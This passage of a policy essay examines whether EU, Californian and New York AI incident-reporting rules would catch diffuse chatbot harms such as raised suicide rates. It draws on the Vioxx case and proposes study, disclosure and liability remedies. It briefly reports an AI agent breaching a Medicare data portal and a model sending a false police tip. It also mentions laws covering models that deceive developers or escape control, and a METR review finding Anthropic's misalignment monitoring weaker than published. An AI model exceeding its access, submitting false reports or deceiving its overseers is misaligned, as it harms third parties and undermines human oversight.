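The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. It does not normally include chatbots that people use for companionship or general advice. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system take effect later. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 as the earliest date for reporting.

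The leading chatbots are more likely to come under the rules for the most advanced models, which require companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The time limits in the table come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have a legal duty to report. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model recalled.

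New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The White House accord is less specific than the Act. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a December deadline for hiring external auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline.

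### Would a small rise in a common harm count?

The hypothetical chatbot described earlier, which raises its users' suicide rate by a fifth, would cause 27,000 extra deaths a year if it had 900 million users.

Thousands of separate suicides linked to an AI model would almost certainly not trigger a report in California. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophe must arise from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law also requires a report when a stolen or altered model or a loss of control leads to injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe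 more likely. The 88,000 or more heart attacks and deaths that Graham attributed to Vioxx would not fit any of these descriptions either. New York's similar definitions have the same gap.

The European rules cover a single death or a serious mental illness, so a company might have to report a suicide if the chat log showed the chatbot encouraging it. Most of the 27,000 deaths would probably leave no such evidence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to judge whether a high-risk system caused a harm. The test is loosely worded, but it is roughly whether the harm would probably not have happened without the incident.

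Statistics alone can satisfy that test only if more than half of the cases are excess cases, which requires a relative risk above 2. At a relative risk of 1.2, only one death in six is excess, so the chatbot is probably not the cause of any particular death. Vioxx would have narrowly failed the test, because the relative risk in APPROVe was 1.92, which makes 48% of the clotting events excess.

The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned departure from how the system should perform. That definition could miss harm from a chatbot that is warm by design, because the chatbot may be working as its maker intended, as Vioxx did when it blocked COX-2.

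The code for the most advanced models is somewhat broader. A company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to serious harm. The report should include related patterns from the company's monitoring, but those patterns do not trigger a report by themselves. The code also gives public mental health as an example of an area of risk to consider, but it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. A company could argue that emotional dependence is not one of these risks, because people can become attached to much weaker chatbots.

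Both European regimes require companies to monitor their products after release, but mainly to check how the technology performs. Monitoring of high-risk systems is meant to confirm that they still comply with the Act. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, as well as support for independent research on a model's effects. A company could do all of this without finding out whether its users were becoming ill more often.

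Regulators could write a reporting trigger based on rates. The same draft guidance treats some patterns of discrimination as reportable, such as a face recognition system frequently misidentifying people from certain ethnic groups, and nobody has to prove what caused any particular error. A similar rule for health could require a report when an illness becomes more common among users than in a suitable comparison group.

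### Delays in reporting single incidents

Recent incidents suggest companies can be slow to disclose even harms that are easy to identify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

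In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam, so the false tip probably did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that the police still objected to Anthropic taking about two months to tell them. That includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip.

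These were discrete incidents, not diffuse harm, and each had a date, a log and an identifiable organisation to notify. They cannot show how long a small rise in psychosis would go unreported, but it would probably be longer, because someone would first have to compare rates.

A 15-day limit might not help, because the European and Californian time limits generally start only when the company learns of the incident. A company that never compares its users' health with other people's may never learn of a diffuse harm, and so may never have to report it. Such deadlines can even discourage companies from looking for these harms.

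### What the public version left out

Published reports can also give too favourable a picture. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their safeguards or training.

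METR also considered examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review shows that withheld material can change an expert's judgement, as the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article could have done. It also shows the value of letting an outsider see such material and publish criticism, which Merck did not allow with its Alzheimer's trials. Because the review concerns catastrophic risk, it is not evidence that Anthropic has hidden any diffuse harm.

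### Remedies based on drug law

**Ordered studies.** In 2007 the FDA gained the power to order drug trials. An AI regulator with a similar power could make a company keep a holdout group and arrange for researchers to compare the users' health. The EU's AI Office can already inspect the offices of companies that build both a chatbot and the model behind it, order them to keep data, and bring in outside experts. But these powers exist to check compliance with the AI Act, and they do not expressly include ordering a study of users' health.

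The regulator would also need a rule for when to order a study. Suppose a company linked 1% of its 900 million users, or nine million people, to death records, and the expected suicide rate was 15 per 100,000 a year. A sequential test with the same boundary as before, 3.5, would typically flag a 20% rise in suicides once the expected number reached 186. That takes 1.24 million person-years, which the nine million users would accumulate in about seven weeks.

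Confounding could cause a false alarm, so the regulator should respond with a randomised comparison rather than an immediate withdrawal. With half of these users on each version, the comparison would take about eight more months, as calculated earlier, provided the company kept both versions unchanged and only one carried the extra risk. The whole process would take less than ten months, compared with four and a half years from VIGOR to the withdrawal of Vioxx.

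**Access for independent researchers.** Companies' terms of service often forbid outsiders from testing models for safety problems. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for this work. The EU code now partly meets this request. Companies that sign it must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

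With this access, a researcher could show that a model encouraged delusions in a test. Finding out how many users had become ill would still require linked health records.

**Published null results.** If companies can choose which studies to publish, even honest studies can mislead readers. Suppose the maker of a harmful chatbot runs ten studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting the harm. On average, two will miss it. If the company publishes only those two, readers will see no significant evidence of harm and will not know about the other eight. Registering every study in advance and publishing every result would prevent this. It would also help companies whose products are safe, because readers would have more reason to trust their null results.

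California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not apply to a misleading claim that a chatbot was good for users' mental health. General consumer protection law might apply, although a regulator would still need the developer's unpublished results to prove the claim misleading.

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an alarming result. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations of that law or a substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Older state rules protect people who report other breaches of the law, but releasing a chatbot that makes its users slightly lonelier may not be illegal. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk even when no law has been broken. That would close the gap, which matters more for diffuse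 harms because outsiders can often see sudden ones for themselves.

In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked the EU's AI Office for a dedicated whistleblower channel. The Commission opened one that November.

**Liability.** Lawsuits could make a company pay for harm that regulators miss, but courts have difficulty with diffuse harm. American civil claimants usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused their injury. At a relative risk of 1.2, every claimant could lose, and the company would pay nothing for 27,000 deaths. At 2.5, every claimant could win, even though 40% of them would have been harmed anyway. A fairer rule would make the company pay in proportion to the share of injuries the product caused, which is one-sixth of each claim at a relative risk of 1.2. But claimants would still need a reliable estimate of the relative risk,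 which usually requires a large study.

Liability can also discourage companies from collecting evidence, as McGregor's account of "incident analogues" suggests. The EU code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could also bar claimants from using a promptly filed report as evidence of fault, while still letting them sue over the harm. The protection should not extend to the underlying data, or a company could shield damaging results by reporting them.

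### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies' practices are still so immature that the companies could disclose much more with little or no harm to privacy, security or trade secrets. This is convincing for study plans and overall rates, which need not identify anyone, but less convincing for linking chats to health records, because the combined data could do great damage if it leaked. Researchers could reduce the danger by leaving out the conversations and linking only the version used, the dates and the amount of use. They could also ask for consent. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but randomly assigning those who agree to one of two versions would still allow a fair comparison of the versions.

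Cost is a stronger objection to disclosure rules for small companies than for large ones. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and the chairs of the EU code expected its safety rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies of that size can analyse logs cheaply, although linking health records would cost more. Regulators would also need money for staff who know enough to read the reports and question them. The chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

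Companies may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. An illness rate reveals almost nothing about how a model works, but a detailed account of a company's monitoring might. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California also exempts incident reports from public records requests. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, due to begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. This secrecy is easier to accept if an independent reviewer can read the full version and say publicly whether the omissions matter, as METR did.

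The last objection is that regulators could receive too many reports of little value. The European Commission's draft guidance defends limiting the reporting duty to serious incidents for this reason. The problem would be severe for a common harm. At the suicide rate assumed above, about 370 of 900 million users would die by suicide every day even if the chatbot were harmless, and about 440 if it raised the rate by a fifth. A regulator that received a separate report on each death would have hundreds of reports to read a day and, without a reliable background rate, could not tell from them whether the chatbot was causing additional deaths.

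Companies could instead report rates every three months for each model version, with the number of users and a comparison group. They would then need to send individual reports only for striking cases, such as a first psychotic episode in which the chat log showed the chatbot introducing the delusion.
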